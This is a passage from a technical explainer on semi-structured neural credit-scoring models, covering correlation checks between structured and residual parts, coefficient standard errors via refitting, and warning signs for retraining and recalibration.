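The third check would detect this, because the stored structured part and the stored residual have a correlation of 0.38 among the new applicants instead of zero. Medina-Olivares and colleagues give two formulas for the structured share, which are equal only if the parts are uncorrelated. Dividing the variance of the structured part by the variance of the logit now gives 0.49, while dividing it by the sum of the two parts' variances gives 0.66. After a new projection, both give 0.80. If the parts were truly uncorrelated,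 the correlation in a sample of 10,000 applicants would usually be within about 0.02 of zero, so the test needs no more than a few months of applications at most lenders.

The FINDR paper includes neither check. It divides borrowers at random and so has no later applicants. The 2026 mortgage study tested its predictions on newer loans, but its published coefficients describe only the training loans.

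### How uncertain are the coefficients?

The published coefficients can change if the model is trained on different borrowers, if training starts from different weights, or if the lender projects on different applicants. The lender can remove the last source of variation by fixing the applicants, but a standard error has to cover the other two.

The usual formula from logistic regression doesn't give valid confidence intervals for the coefficients of a semi-structured model, because it treats everything outside the coefficients as known. Dorigatti, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *Frequentist Uncertainty Quantification in Semi-Structured Neural Networks*, show that ignoring the network's variance makes the intervals too narrow, so effects look significant too often. They treat the network's output as a random quantity with a known variance and widen the intervals to account for it. In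 their experiments, the wider intervals contained the true coefficients more often than those from simpler methods, including plain averaging over several models. The method needs an estimate of the network's variance from some other technique, so it can be only as good as that estimate.

A lender can also get a standard error for each coefficient by retraining the model perhaps 50 times. Each time, it draws borrowers at random, with replacement, until it has a new training sample of the original size, trains the model from a new random start and projects the result on the fixed set of applicants. The standard deviation of a coefficient's estimates across these runs is its standard error.

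Take a lender with only 100 defaulters. When default is rare and the variables are uncorrelated, the standard error of a logistic regression coefficient is about one divided by the square root of the number of defaulters, for a variable measured in standard deviations. Here that is 0.10. Suppose that different random starts add variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two sources are independent, the total is √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18:

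| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for a utilisation coefficient of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the random start | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| One model, both sources | 0.18 | 0.45 to 1.15 |
| Average of ten models, both sources | 0.11 | 0.58 to 1.02 |

The last row applies if the lender uses the average of ten models' logits as its score. Because the projection is linear, each coefficient of the average score is the average of that coefficient across the ten models. Averaging reduces the variation from random starts but can't make up for having few defaulters.

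Intervals from repeated refits on past borrowers don't show what would happen in a different economy, and they don't correct for penalties that shrink every version of the model in the same direction. The 2026 mortgage study publishes 95% intervals, but the one for co-operative flats is surprisingly narrow for such a rare category. Intervals from repeated refits would probably have been much wider.

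A refusal letter has to describe the model that made the decision, and that model's coefficients are known exactly, so a wide interval around a coefficient doesn't make the letter wrong. The uncertainty matters to a validator who wants to know whether a coefficient reflects how borrowers behave, or whether the next version of the model will give the same applicant different reasons.

### When to retrain

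The US agencies leave it to banks to set thresholds for acceptable performance, and none of the semi-structured credit studies proposes any. A lender can at least sort the warning signs by how soon they appear and what they require:

| Warning sign | When it appears | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The structured part and residual become correlated | Within months | Recompute the projection and update the published coefficients |
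| Many applicants differ from anyone in the training data | Within months | Send them to loan officers until their outcomes are known |
| More borrowers default than the model predicted | After a year or so | Recalibrate the PDs |
| The model's lead over a simple scorecard disappears | After a year or so | Retrain and validate again, or return to the scorecard |

For example, 2,000 loans with an average PD of 7% should produce about 140 defaults. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11, so 175 defaults would be a strong sign that the PDs are too low. The threshold for concluding this should be somewhat higher than the calculation implies, because borrowers tend to default together in a downturn.

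How the lender recalibrates the model affects the explanations. If the lender multiplies every logit by a constant and adds another, the contributions are rescaled and still add up to the final logit. If it replaces the PDs with a few risk grades, each with its own default rate, the contributions no longer add up, and the lender has to work out its reasons again from the graded score.
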